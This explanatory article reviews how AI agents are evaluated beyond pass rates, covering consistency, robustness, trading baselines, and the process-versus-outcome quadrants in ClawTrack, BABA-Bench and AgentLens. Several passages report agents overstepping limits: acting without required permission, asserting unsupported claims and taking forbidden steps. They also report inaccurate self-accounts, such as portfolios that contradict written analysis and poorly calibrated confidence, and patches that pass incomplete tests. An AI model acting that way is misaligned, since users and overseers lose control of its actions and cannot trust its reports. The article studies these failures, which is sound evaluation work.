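A bigger limitation is that consistent failure earns the same score as consistent success. An agent that fails every task scores a perfect 1, and one that passes each task 10% of the time scores the same on average as one that passes each task 90% of the time. Evaluators therefore need to consider consistency together with the pass rate. Using both, they can distinguish agents that look the same in a single run, such as the two in the previous section that both scored 60%.

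The study then changed the conditions in three ways:

- GPT-4o rewrote each instruction five times in the style of a hurried user, with typing errors, fragments and phrases like "latest census pls", while keeping the meaning.
- The tools returned the same information in a different form. A flight database might give a departure time as 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00 and rename the field that contained it.
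- Tool calls had a 20% chance of triggering a simulated fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a refused connection.

Robustness to each change is the pass rate under the new conditions divided by the original pass rate, capped at 1. An agent whose pass rate falls from 60% to 45% when users rephrase their requests has a prompt robustness of 0.75.

Across models spanning 26 months, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, an average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the agents' confidence estimates, improved only slightly. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and almost zero on GAIA. Outcome consistency was modest even for the newest models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The study suggests that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more from run to run. Smaller models may also be consistent partly because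 they fail the same tasks every time. The study gives consistent failure as the likely reason some models became more consistent on harder tasks.

Rewording the instructions caused the most trouble. Most of the newest models handled this well on τ-bench, where only a few sequences of actions make sense, but several lost considerable accuracy on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead to a different web search. Passes on the original GAIA wording are therefore poor evidence that these agents would handle the same question if another user worded it differently.

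By contrast, most models did nearly as well with faulty tools and altered formats as without. The result for faults is less impressive than it sounds, because in the published pseudocode the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times. The retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three fail in 10.5% of cases, so only about 2% of all calls return an error that the agent has to handle. An agent that makes 20 calls would see no error in roughly two runs out of three. By the study's own account, its changes cover only a small part of what agents meet in use.

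The researchers also asked each agent, after it had finished, how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent that could recognise its own doubtful passes could warn users with little extra effort. On τ-bench, however, for every model except Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, keeping only the runs with the highest confidence did no better than keeping runs at random.

Changing the test conditions detects success that depended on a particular phrasing or format, or on a reliable network, but only if the tester thinks to vary that condition. The pass/fail check usually stays the same, so an agent that leaves the text conversion out of its Django password patch will pass however the issue is reworded. The robustness ratio also compares averages. If rewording makes an agent fail five tasks it had passed and pass five it had failed, the agent still scores a perfect 1, although ten of its results have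 changed.

### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

One could reply that reliability is the same as being good at the tasks. An agent that always succeeds is consistent, so developers could concentrate on making agents more capable, and reliability would follow.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* accepts this for a perfectly accurate agent, and compares the case to a perfectly accurate classifier, which is also perfectly fair because it makes no errors for any group. But it argues that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks, and will probably stay that way because the field keeps designing harder tests. Imperfect agents with equal accuracy can still differ in reliability. An owner can keep an agent away from tasks it always fails, or fix the cause, but can do neither if it fails on different tasks each time. An agent may also do well on the benchmark as written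 but much worse after small changes to it.

The objection is stronger than the reply suggests, because capability starts to guarantee consistency well before it reaches 100%. For an average success probability μ, outcome consistency without small-sample bias can't fall below (2μ − 1)². This minimum is only 0.04 when μ is 60%, but it rises to 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%. Repeating the runs will therefore add little information on a benchmark that an agent has nearly mastered.

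Robustness has no such minimum. An agent that passes 95% of tasks under the original conditions could pass 90% or 30% under others, and the original score does not indicate which. So there is still reason to test under altered conditions even when agents become very good at the original tasks.

The paper also considers whether reliability is always desirable. A tool for brainstorming should not produce the same ideas every time, and training an agent to be consistent may discourage it from exploring other approaches. DeepSWE-preview's 11-point loss at temperature 0 suggests that some agents need the variation.

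### Comparing with random choices

In software repair, the bug stays the same from one run to the next, but in a market, a sensible decision can lose money and a silly one can make a profit. Replaying the same months of prices many times averages out only the randomness in the agent, because every run still benefits or suffers from the same market conditions.

To separate luck from competence, Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, compares the agents' returns with what random choices would have earned. Six models, ranging from a small Llama model to mid-size commercial ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded shares in 56 large American companies in three periods: the rising market of 2026, the falling market of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. They made decisions once a week, across 91 runs in total.

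For each purchase or sale, Wang replaced the company with a random one from the same sector, kept the day and the direction of the trade, and calculated the return over the next five days relative to the overall American market. Doing this 1,000 times for a run gives the range of results an agent would get by picking companies at random within the same sectors. A real run whose decisions did better on average than 700 of the 1,000 random versions is at the 70th percentile.

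An agent with no skill would average the 50th percentile, and these runs averaged the 54th. Seven of the 91 runs were above the 95th percentile, compared with the four or five expected by chance alone, but six were below the 5th. Anyone who looked only at the top seven could have concluded that those agents were skilful. The stocks that the agents sold beat the market by an average of 0.32% over the next five days, so the agents would have done better to keep them.

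Differences between runs of the same model were large compared with those between models. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in the random seed (the number that sets up a run's random choices), ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026, the average returns of the best and worst models were only 8.7 points apart. These figures aren't fully comparable, since the 5.2 covers all three periods, including the turbulent 2020, while the 8.7 is for 2026 alone. Even so, one run per model seems too few to rank models whose averages are mostly closer together than two runs of the same model. Runs repeated with the same seed still differed by 5.4 points, though small changes to the code may have contributed.

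What counts as luck depends on which choices the baseline randomises. In a second test, Wang kept each run's daily holdings but replaced the companies with random ones. The agents' returns averaged the 48th percentile against random companies from the same sector and the 55th against companies from any sector, so their choice of sectors may have added a little, but their choice of companies within those sectors added nothing. Neither test measures how well the agents chose when to hold shares, because the random portfolios invest the same proportion of the money on the same days. Their timing was among their worst decisions. On average they had 69% of their money in shares at the peak before the 2020 crash, 14% at the bottom, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

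### Dividing up the return

A related method asks how much of an agent's return any similar portfolio would have earned. Someone who holds shares in a rising market will probably make money without choosing them well. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, applied this to ten models trading the 300 large Chinese companies of the CSI300 index between January 2024 and April 2026. For each day, they split the return of every company into parts:

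return = common market return + Σ (exposure to a style × return on that style) + remainder

A style is a trait that many shares have in common, such as having risen recently or having volatile prices. The remainder is what was particular to the company. Adding up the remainders in proportion to the agent's holdings gives the contribution of its stock selection, which investors call alpha. Averaged over several runs, four of the ten agents had these results, in percentage points:

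| | Market | Styles | Stock selection | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8 | +29.2 | −0.7 | +70.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0 | +16.6 | +0.2 | +51.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0 | +11.8 | −14.9 | +36.9 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1 | +22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

Qwen3.6-Plus earned 18.5 points more than Claude Opus 4.7, but all of its lead came from market and style exposure. Nine of the ten agents lost money through stock selection, including several with excellent total returns. Zhu and colleagues conclude that total return overstates skill. Wang found much the same in America, where market and style exposure accounted for 78% of the median run's return and no run's stock-selection return was statistically distinguishable from zero.

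That last finding is weaker than it seems. A year of daily prices is so noisy that the test could confirm a gain from selection in a single run only if it was at least about 14% a year, so a moderately skilled agent would also have failed. The average over all 91 runs is better evidence. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any general talent for picking shares in these models is probably small. Wang did not test larger models, so the result does not rule out such a talent in them.

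Whether a style return is luck is also debatable. An agent that judged correctly that rising shares would keep rising deserves some credit. But all ten agents in China gained between 11 and 29 points from styles, so the gains could equally reflect a shared habit that happened to suit those two years. A single period can't settle this. A tester would need to change the conditions by including periods in which the same styles lost money.

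### Advantages that a random baseline misses

An agent can also beat random choices by having information that it should not have. Wang tested a rule that buys a company's shares after good earnings news and bets against them after bad news. The rule gained 0.32% per trade when the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, as many trading tests do. But this method pairs a headline published at 4:05 p.m. with that day's 4:00 p.m. closing price, so the rule can trade on news that nobody had yet. When Wang released each headline at the time it was published and traded at the next opening price, the same rule lost 0.07% per trade. Trades in randomly chosen companies would not have benefited from the early headlines, so comparing the rule with them would have made the faulty test look like evidence of skill.

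Memory causes a similar problem. GPT-5.6 Luna was asked, without any data, how individual shares had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.69 with the actual movements. For dates after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which was not clearly distinguishable from zero. An agent that remembers which shares went up will beat random choices without any ability to invest. Both trading studies therefore hid company names and dates. Zhu and colleagues tested their masking by asking ten models to identify the company and date from the masked data. They allowed five guesses at the company and an error of about a week and a half in the date. The most successful model got both right in only 1.5% of cases.

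These precautions remove known advantages, but a good return still doesn't show whether the agent's reasoning produced it. *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026) scored agents' records of their decisions as well as their returns, in a year of simulated trading on historical prices and four weeks of practice trading on live ones. A language model supplied part of the score. The agent with the best decision-making score did not have the best return for the risk it took. In both tests, the agents' portfolios also systematically departed from their written analysis. A chance baseline, a total return or a pass rate can't detect this, because none of them takes the written analysis into account.

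## How does a quadrant analysis combine outcome and process scores?

A quadrant analysis plots each run on a chart with its outcome score on one axis and process score on the other, then divides the chart into four quadrants.

The evaluator first chooses an outcome score and a process score, then sets a cut-off for each. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), for example, grades both from 0 to 1 and requires at least 0.75 for outcome and 0.60 for process. If the outcome is simply pass or fail, only the process score needs a cut-off. Each run then falls into one of four groups: sound passes, weak passes, sound failures and weak failures. "Sound" means only that the process score met the cut-off, and "weak" that it fell below it. Finally, the evaluator reports each group as a share of all runs, and the two passing groups also as shares of the passes.

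Weak passes can be counted as a share of all runs or as a share of passes, and the two figures can differ widely. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that act as advocates for patients, agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but broke at least one procedural rule in 254 of those 921. These weak passes make up 12.9% of all runs and 27.6% of passes. The first figure shows how often agents produced a weak pass, and the second shows how likely a pass was to be weak. An agent that rarely passes will have few weak passes as a share of all runs, even if nearly all its passes are weak.

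### Four ways to score a process

Evaluators can compare a run with known good paths, as Sahoo and colleagues do for coding agents. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *How GUI Agents Fail*, do this for agents that operate phone apps. They mapped ten apps as networks of 2,909 screens, linked by the actions that lead from one to another. For each of 169 tasks, they marked the part of the map that leads to the goal, including alternative routes. They labelled each step of a run as on the path, off the path, returning to it or making no progress. An agent may lose marks for taking a good route that nobody has mapped.

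The second method is to give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria with points for each. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, divide the points an agent earns by the points available. Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. If the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has no organic, the rubric should score only one of the two purchases. They write the rubric before the judge sees the run, because a model that writes and scores a rubric at the same time tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. They also try to penalise an early mistake only once, not again at every later step it affects. A rubric can also include forbidden steps. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test in which agents investigate patients' records, uses a rubric written by a clinical board. Its "defect-free accuracy" counts a correct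 verdict only if the agent avoided every forbidden step.

Explicit rule checks leave less to a judge's discretion. Among the 254 weak passes in *BABA-Bench*, the most common fault was going ahead without a permission the agent needed (164 runs). In 126 runs the agent did or said something it had no evidence for, and in 88 it did something the rules forbid; some runs had more than one of these faults. But the meaning of a violation depends on the rule. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a perfect score on a later version of τ-bench, and found at least one violation in 48 of them (83%). One very common violation was writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same message. This broke the protocol but did not necessarily change the result, so those 48 passes were not necessarily all lucky.

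Finally, evaluators can count behaviour such as steps, loops and retries, but these counts are easier to collect than to interpret. In *DeployBench* (2026), where agents have to get research software installed and running, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 58.7 steps and did worse than GPT-5.3-Codex, which averaged 44.5. Grok-4.20 appeared to use only 10.4 commands per task, but these contained 115.3 smaller commands when split up. The kind of work the agents did was more informative than the amount. In failed runs, they spent less time inspecting the machine and more time repeating installations and builds.

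The choice of method can change which passes count as weak. Of the 1,294 successful runs that Zhang and colleagues recorded, 663 (51.24%) contained a step off the path or a loop. In 126 of those, the agent looped without leaving the path, so a path comparison alone would have rated them as clean.

### What each group suggests

Sound passes are the most likely to reflect competence, although a careful agent can still leave a fault that the check misses. Weak passes are the most likely to reflect luck. *OpenClawBench* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to label 31,135 passing runs on tool-use tasks. The model marked 9.33% as having a faulty process, such as ignoring an error or changing a file before working out what the user meant. Whether a pass is weak can depend on how a faulty process is defined. For example, an agent may answer a question about a well-established fact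 from memory instead of using its tools. The human annotators who checked the labels accepted this unless the task asked for verification, but under a stricter standard these would be weak passes.

Weak failures are usually the easiest to explain, because the trajectory contains a visible fault that could have caused the failure. Sound failures have several possible explanations:

- Something outside the agent's control got in the way. In the scheme used by Rosset and colleagues, an agent that finds the right product but meets a login page before it can add it to the basket gets full marks for process. The same goes for sold-out items and closed businesses.
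- The agent made a mistake near the end. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025), based on a manual reading of 900 runs, describes "last-mile" failures in which the reasoning was correct but the output was wrong.
- The check was wrong, as with the faulty τ-bench airline tasks.
- The process score missed something. Rosset and colleagues treat an unrequested purchase, such as a warranty, as almost always a failure, but it costs the agent only some of its process points.

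Runs that fail despite a sound process can need different remedies, so an evaluator has to read them before deciding what to fix. Liu and colleagues tell annotators not to infer a bad process from a failed outcome, since the tools may have been unavailable or the task ambiguous. Their data provide little evidence of how often this happens, because at most 129 of their 31,264 runs failed.

### A vendor's version

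Automation Anywhere's *A Framework for Evaluating Goal-Based AI Agents*, a 2026 white paper from a company that sells business automation software, plots task success against "trajectory accuracy". The first score covers whether the agent completed the business objective fully and correctly. The second covers whether it took steps in a logical order, made unnecessary tool calls or relied on unfounded assumptions. The company's names for the quadrants resemble those in the older decision matrix:

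| | Russo and Schoemaker | Amstat News | Automation Anywhere | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound pass | Deserved success | Deserved win | Optimal success | Reliable pass |
| Weak pass | Dumb luck | Dumb luck | Scrappy win | Lucky pass |
| Sound failure | Bad break | Bad beat | Near miss | (no name) |
| Weak failure | Poetic justice | Just deserts | Total failure | (no name) |

"Scrappy win" is the more cautious name for a weak pass because it describes how the agent worked without attributing the pass to luck. "Bad break" suggests that a failure was due to bad luck, while "near miss" in the white paper refers to an agent that follows the procedure but gets the final output wrong, often through a small omission or formatting error.

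The white paper reports scrappy wins for 22.0% of GPT-4o mini's results and 13.6% of GPT-4.1's, and suggests that smaller and older models rely on them more. It doesn't give the number of runs or any confidence intervals. With 100 independent runs per model, the 95% interval for the 8.4-point difference would be about −2 to 19 points, so the models might not differ at all. With 1,000 runs each, it would be about 5 to 12 points. The paper also omits its cut-offs, so readers can't tell how bad a process had to be to count as scrappy.

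The white paper also reports that scores diverged in over 40% of cases for agents working on sales deals and customer retention. A case counted as divergent if task success exceeded trajectory accuracy by more than 0.3, so this isn't the share of cases in the scrappy quadrant. A run with scores of 1.0 and 0.65 would count towards the 40%, but would be an optimal success if the process cut-off were 0.6. A run with scores of 0.5 and 0.1 would also count, although it might well be a failure. The company's follow-up paper (Wright, Lee and colleagues, 2026, in *Building Better Agents*) restates the finding as scrappy wins in over 40% of runs on complex agent types, which the original figure doesn't support.

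### Two agents with the same pass rate

Suppose two new agents, A and B, each pass 70 of 100 runs:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sound passes | 63 | 42 |
| Weak passes | 7 | 28 |
| Sound failures | 21 | 6 |
| Weak failures | 9 | 24 |
| Weak passes as a share of passes | 10% | 40% |
| Sound runs as a share of all runs | 84% | 48% |

The pass rate doesn't show these differences. A worked soundly in 84 runs and B in 48. Someone who had to rely on a pass without checking it would probably prefer one of A's. A also worked soundly in 70% of its failures, compared with 20% for B. If login pages and faulty checks caused A's 21 sound failures, A could be much better than its pass rate suggests.

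The table doesn't prove that A is the better agent, however. According to the column in Amstat News, people instinctively group decisions by outcome, while a decision analyst groups them by process. When the runs are grouped by process, B has the higher pass rate in both groups. It passed 88% of its sound runs (42 of 48) against A's 75% (63 of 84), and 54% of its weak runs (28 of 52) against A's 44% (7 of 16). The overall pass rates are equal only because A works soundly more often. B may be good at something that the process score does not measure, or A may have had more of the tasks that were impossible to finish.

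If the evaluator ran the same tasks again under the same conditions, both agents should again pass about 70. Some of B's lucky passes would become failures, but on average as many unlucky failures would become passes. The difference in process matters if it helps predict which tasks the agent will pass again, or what will happen when the conditions change.

### ClawTrack

Wu and colleagues provide one of the most detailed attempts to score both dimensions. They tested 21 models on 320 tasks in areas such as finance, law, travel and office work, with three runs per task. The agents used simulated services with fixed data. The outcome score is

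safety × (0.8 × completion + 0.2 × recovery from tool errors)

where safety is 0 if the agent did something seriously unsafe and 1 otherwise. A judge scores the process turn by turn on four dimensions: goal alignment (whether the agent is pursuing the right sub-goal), efficiency, use of the available information, and verification of results. The score for a turn is

goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × information use + 0.2 × verification)

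and the process score is the average over all turns. An agent that efficiently pursues the wrong goal therefore gets close to nothing for that turn.

In one example, Claude Opus 4.7 had to find a university paper about an experiment and use it to calculate the volume of a fish bag. The agent got the right answer in six turns. On the third turn it opened an irrelevant page and scored 0.3 for goal alignment, 0.1 for efficiency, 0.2 for information use and 0.5 for verification, for a turn score of 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.066. The other five turns scored between 0.63 and 0.94, so the run averaged 0.662 and counted as a sound pass. A seventh turn as bad as the third would have lowered the average to 0.577 and made the run a weak pass.

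The study analysed 13,641 trials on the tasks without images or video. Process scores correlated with success at 0.466 and averaged 0.945 standard deviations higher in passing runs than in failing ones. If the scores in both groups are roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen passing run would have a higher process score than a randomly chosen failing run about three times out of four. The process score therefore helps predict the outcome but often doesn't match it, as a quadrant analysis requires.

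Some of the correlation between outcome and process scores comes from how they are built. Recovering from tool errors counts towards the outcome score, although it is arguably a matter of process. The rubric generator is also given the reference solution, so a run that moves toward the expected answer is likely to score well on process too.

Wu and colleagues use two cases to illustrate how outcome and process scores can disagree. In the lucky pass, the agent got a perfect outcome score but only 0.38 for process, because it spent turns 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before coming across the answer. They argue that its persistently low goal alignment shows it was repeating itself aimlessly, whereas a competent agent would have refined its approach. This is plausible, but an agent that always keeps searching for long enough might find the answer every time.

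In the other case, which they call an attributed failure, the agent pursued the right goal and used its information well in the early turns, but it rarely checked its results, and its final, unverified answer scored 0. They attribute the failure to the missing checks. One run can't establish this, particularly since many agents evidently skip the checks and still pass. Poor verification is common across all the models, and verification differs less between passes and failures than the other three dimensions do.

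It is unclear how many passes were lucky overall. According to the paper, requiring both cut-offs "filters 21.2% of lucky passes", which could mean that 21.2% of passes were lucky or that the rule removed 21.2% of the lucky ones. The first reading makes more sense, but we can't check it against the main results, because their Pass@3 and Pass^3 figures count a run as a pass only if it meets both cut-offs, and so count lucky passes as failures.

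The default judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was also one of the models under test, and had the highest average process score on the tasks without images or video. To check whether the choice of judge mattered, Wu and colleagues had Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and two Gemini models grade the same trajectories. The correlation between pairs of judges averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.77, which is good evidence that they largely agreed on which work was better. But two judges can be perfectly correlated even if one always gives scores 0.1 lower, which would push many runs below the 0.60 cut-off. All four judges also used the same rubrics, most of which Opus 4.8 had drafted from examples by human experts.

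One experiment suggests that process scores capture something useful. Wu and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters on 5,000 successful trajectories from other tests. Its average outcome score on ClawTrack rose from 0.505 to 0.551 when they picked the trajectories at random, and to 0.637 when they picked those with the highest process scores. The high-scoring set may have differed in other ways, for example by containing more runs from the strongest agents, so better process might not explain the whole gain.

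### Why the cleanest successes can mislead

It is tempting to look only at passing runs and ask which agent produced the best work. A study of robots shows why this can go badly wrong. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRM-as-a-Judge*, tested five robot policies, the learned programs that turn camera images into movements. Each made 50 attempts at each task, including handing over a microphone. A separate model estimated from video how much of the task was complete at each moment, from 0 to 1. The efficiency score is roughly

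final progress × (net progress ÷ total movement in progress, forwards and backwards)

A robot that goes steadily from 0 to 1 scores 1. If it reaches 0.6, slips back to 0.4 and then finishes, it has moved 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.4 in total and scores 1/1.4, or about 0.71. The study multiplies these scores by 100. Three of the policies had these results on the microphone task:

| | Efficiency, successes only | Efficiency, all attempts | Completed |
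|---|---|---|---|
| DP | 94.9 | 66.0 | 44% |
| π0 | 88.4 | 88.1 | 98% |
| RDT | 84.5 | 84.2 | 100% |

DP had the cleanest successes but failed more than half the time. Ji and colleagues suggest that it does well until something goes wrong, then recovers poorly. Most of its difficult attempts failed, so they weren't counted in its average for successes. The other policies succeeded in more of their difficult attempts, and those less tidy successes lowered their averages.

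An agent that corrects its mistakes can have messier passing runs, on average, than one that gives up after a mistake, because its passes include the runs in which it recovered. Evaluators should therefore report process quality for all runs, alongside the pass rate.

Looking only at runs in which something went wrong can also mislead. Of the eleven models that Zhang and colleagues tested on phone apps, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate, at 63.9%, but the lowest recovery score, which measures how often and how quickly an agent returns to the path after leaving it. This may be a real weakness. But only one other model left the path less, so the occasions when GPT-5.6 Sol did may have been unusually difficult.

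### Does a weak process mean a fragile success?

An evaluator could test this by rerunning the tasks that passed. In the example above, B should pass the tasks behind its 28 weak passes less often on fresh runs than the tasks behind its 42 sound ones. Including several agents would help, because a hard task can make every agent both work badly and fail often. If one agent passed a task soundly and another passed it weakly, the evaluator could rerun both and see which passes more often. Comparing a sound and a weak pass by the same agent on the same task would be pointless, since both have the same success probability by definition. Reruns under the same conditions would not detect luck that comes from those conditions or from a gap in the check.

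*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) provides indirect evidence from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 office and technical tasks three times each. For each task, Lee listed the tools that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out runs by related models. A run's score is the number of tools it shares with this list, divided by the number of tools that appear in either the run or the list. Lee then looked at 488 cases in which the same model both passed and failed the same task. The passing runs scored higher, but only by 0.060 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 40% of cases they were no closer to the list than the failing runs.

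Lee argues that drifting away from the usual tools causes failure. The comparison rules out differences between models and between tasks, but Lee acknowledges that something that varied from run to run could have affected both the choice of tools and the result. For instance, an unexpected error might make an agent try unusual tools and also make it more likely to fail. A list of tools is a crude measure of process, so a good rubric might predict success better. Still, these results give little reason to assume that a pass by an unusual route is fragile.

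Retries are also a doubtful sign. Lee found that agents retried a failed tool after about 47% of errors in both successful and failed runs. The failed runs in *DeployBench* spent more time on repeated attempts, but that could be because they ran into more errors.

Some weak passes are repeatable. In an example that Wright and colleagues call "a textbook Scrappy Win," an agent has to send an alert about a sales deal. Across runs, it consistently chose an alert type that the tool does not accept, got an error, and then succeeded with a valid one. The success was clumsy but doesn't seem to have depended on a lucky choice, although it did require the tool to reject the first attempt. If the tool accepted any alert type, the agent would send the wrong one and get no error prompting it to correct the mistake.

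## What did process scoring find in coding agents that passed their tests?

Sahoo and colleagues built AgentLens to measure how many passes in software repair come from poor work. They collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, all in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold. Scoring a run requires several passing runs of the same task for comparison, and only 47 of the tasks had enough. This left 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed and 679 failed. Of the passes, 122 (10.7%) were "Lucky". This rate may not hold for very hard tasks, because the excluded tasks were ones that agents rarely solved, where lucky passes would be most expected.

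### From a log to a score

AgentLens first sorts each action into one of four stages. Searching the code counts as exploration, editing the source code as implementation, running tests as verification, and thinking or bookkeeping as orchestration. An agent may read a file to find the bug or to check its own edit, so the label can also depend on whether the agent has already edited the source code and whether the file is a test. Fixed rules assign all the labels, without a language model. To check the rules, five software engineers and two language models labelled 200 actions. They reached a consensus on 192, and the rules gave the same label for 93.8% of those. The rules slightly overcounted verification, labelling 63 actions that way where the consensus had 55.

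AgentLens then merges five passing runs of the task into a tree called a prefix tree acceptor. Runs follow the same path while their actions match, and the tree branches where they differ. On one task from the astronomy library Astropy, the tree splits at the eighth step into two groups of valid solutions. Two actions count as the same if, for example, they concern the same function, cover line ranges that overlap by at least 30%, or are similar search commands. An agent is therefore not penalized for using a different search tool from the reference runs.

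The comparison produces four signals, each between 0 and 1:

- Temporal profile (weight 0.35) divides the run into thirds and compares the mix of stages in each third with the mix in the tree. An agent that edits code before reading any would score badly.
- Coherence (weight 0.30) measures how steadily the agent moves forward through the stages.
- Structural alignment (weight 0.20) measures how closely the run follows the most similar path in the tree.
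- Coverage (weight 0.15) is the share of all the actions in the tree, on every branch, that the run also contains.

Coherence is the only one that ignores the tree. It is roughly

forward moves ÷ (forward moves + backward moves) × (1 − blind retries ÷ all moves)

Suppose an agent explores, edits and tests, then explores, edits and tests again. It has made four forward moves and one backward move, so with no blind retries it scores 4/5 = 0.8. Going through the stages once, in order, would score 1. But the agent may have gone back because a test exposed a fault in its first fix, in which case it lost marks for responding sensibly.

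Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights on a separate pilot set of 278 runs to best distinguish passing runs from failing ones. A low combined score therefore means that a run looks like those that usually fail, so there is some reason to suspect luck if it passes.

The tiers come from a quality score between 0 and 100, which includes 10 points for passing. Passing runs are Lucky if they score below 47, Solid if they score higher, and Ideal if they are among the best. Failing runs are Partial-fail if they stayed fairly close to a known good path and Off-track if they did not. In a quadrant analysis, a Lucky run is a weak pass and a Partial-fail run is a sound failure. Partial-fail runs made up 54.9% of the failures. Sahoo and colleagues call them structurally recoverable, meaning the agent had a reasonable strategy and made a local error. The score alone can't show that a small correction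 would have made them pass.

### Five kinds of Lucky pass

A decision tree assigns each Lucky pass to one of five categories:

| Category | Runs | Share | What the log shows | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute-force convergence | 42 | 34.4% | Retries and loops until a fix works | 857,000 |
| Incomplete implementation | 41 | 33.6% | Signs of a partial fix, with little overlap with known good paths | 162,000 |
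| Minimal and unverified | 19 | 15.6% | At most eight steps, with no checking | 34,000 |
| Divergent but valid | 15 | 12.3% | A different approach from those in the tree | 233,000 |
| Excessive exploration | 5 | 4.1% | A long, unfocused search | 1,377,000 |

The cost of these passes would matter to a business even if none of them were lucky. Brute-force passes used about 25 times as many tokens as minimal ones, and on average more than half of their steps were wasted. One exploring agent used 2.62 million tokens on a one-line fix.

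Blind retries occur in both Ideal and Lucky runs, but each instance wastes an average of 2.7 steps in Ideal runs and 11.4 in Lucky runs. A tester who only counted retries would miss most of this difference.

The models varied widely, both in how often their passes were Lucky and in how this compared with their pass rates. Ranks are in brackets:

| Model | Pass rate | Quality of passes | Quality of failures | Lucky share of passes |
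|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 87.9% (1) | 66.2 (2) | 55.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% (2) | 67.4 (1) | 57.7 | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% (3) | 56.7 (6) | 42.4 | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 64.6% (4) | 56.1 (7) | 37.4 | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.9% (5) | 54.7 (8) | 34.6 | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 45.9% (6) | 58.3 (5) | 37.7 | 15.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.9% (7) | 59.2 (4) | 39.3 | 7.6% |
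| GPT-4o | 34.9% (8) | 63.4 (3) | 47.1 | 4.1% |

Models with similar Lucky rates had different weaknesses. Of Opus 4.6's 35 Lucky passes, 17 were minimal and unverified, while 23 of GPT-4.1's 26 came from brute force or excessive exploration. Incomplete implementations made up 12 of GPT-5.3-Codex's 17 Lucky passes. Ten of the 47 tasks accounted for 77 of the 122 Lucky passes, and a single task from Requests, a Python library for web traffic, accounted for 16, so a different selection of tasks could have given quite different rates.

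### How many of them were lucky?

The 15 "divergent but valid" passes should not count as lucky. Sahoo and colleagues call this the least concerning category and attribute the low scores partly to gaps in the tree. Excluding these passes lowers the overall rate from 10.7% to 9.4% and does not change the order of the models.

According to Sahoo and colleagues, the agents with incomplete implementations fixed only part of the problem and passed because the tests did not cover the rest, which would be a different kind of luck from that of the brute-force passes. But AgentLens assigns this category automatically from signals in the log, such as overlap with the reference runs, which averaged 16.7%. Low overlap does not prove that a patch is incomplete, because the measure counts the actions on every branch of the tree, and an agent that follows one branch efficiently can't cover the others. Running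 the stronger tests that Yu and colleagues wrote for the same benchmark would show more directly how many of the 41 patches were faulty.

The minimal passes may be the least affected by chance. On one task from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, all six Lucky passes were short, unchecked fixes by Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had only about five scored runs per task on average, so it must have passed this task on most or all of its attempts, which suggests it could reliably produce the right fix without testing. Skipping the tests is still risky on tasks where the agent's first idea is wrong.

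Sahoo and colleagues found "missing verification" in 94.3% of Lucky passes, but they also report some verification in 40–60% of the brute-force and incomplete runs and in 87% of the divergent ones. The 94.3% presumably includes runs that did some checking but skipped a check that the reference runs had made.

Sahoo and colleagues report no reruns of Lucky passes, so the 10.7% is only the share of passes with a poor process score. The share that would often fail if rerun could be higher or lower. Their released data contain an average of four or five runs per pairing of model and task, which is enough for a quick first check of whether Lucky passes are harder to repeat than clean ones.

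### References built from passes

The tree uses passing runs as examples of good work, although some of them may be Lucky. On 30 of the 47 tasks, the runs eligible for the tree included at least one Lucky pass. Sahoo and colleagues tested whether this mattered by rebuilding the trees with and without Lucky runs. Excluding them raised the Lucky rate from 8.3% to 9.2% and left the ranking of models unchanged. Including Lucky runs had therefore made the scoring a little too lenient, and correcting this would strengthen the paper's claim.

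The starting Lucky rate of 8.3% was lower than the original 10.7% because the rebuilt trees used a new random draw of passing runs and excluded the model being scored. Roughly a fifth of the original Lucky rate therefore depended on how the references were put together. Similarly, on a single Astropy task in the pilot study, the choice of reference runs affected the results more than the order of merging them. Changing how much two actions must overlap to count as the same had almost no effect.

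Excluding Lucky runs also does not remove tidy runs that produced a faulty patch. Yu and colleagues found many faulty patches on the same benchmark, so some of the "known good" paths here probably lead to incomplete fixes.

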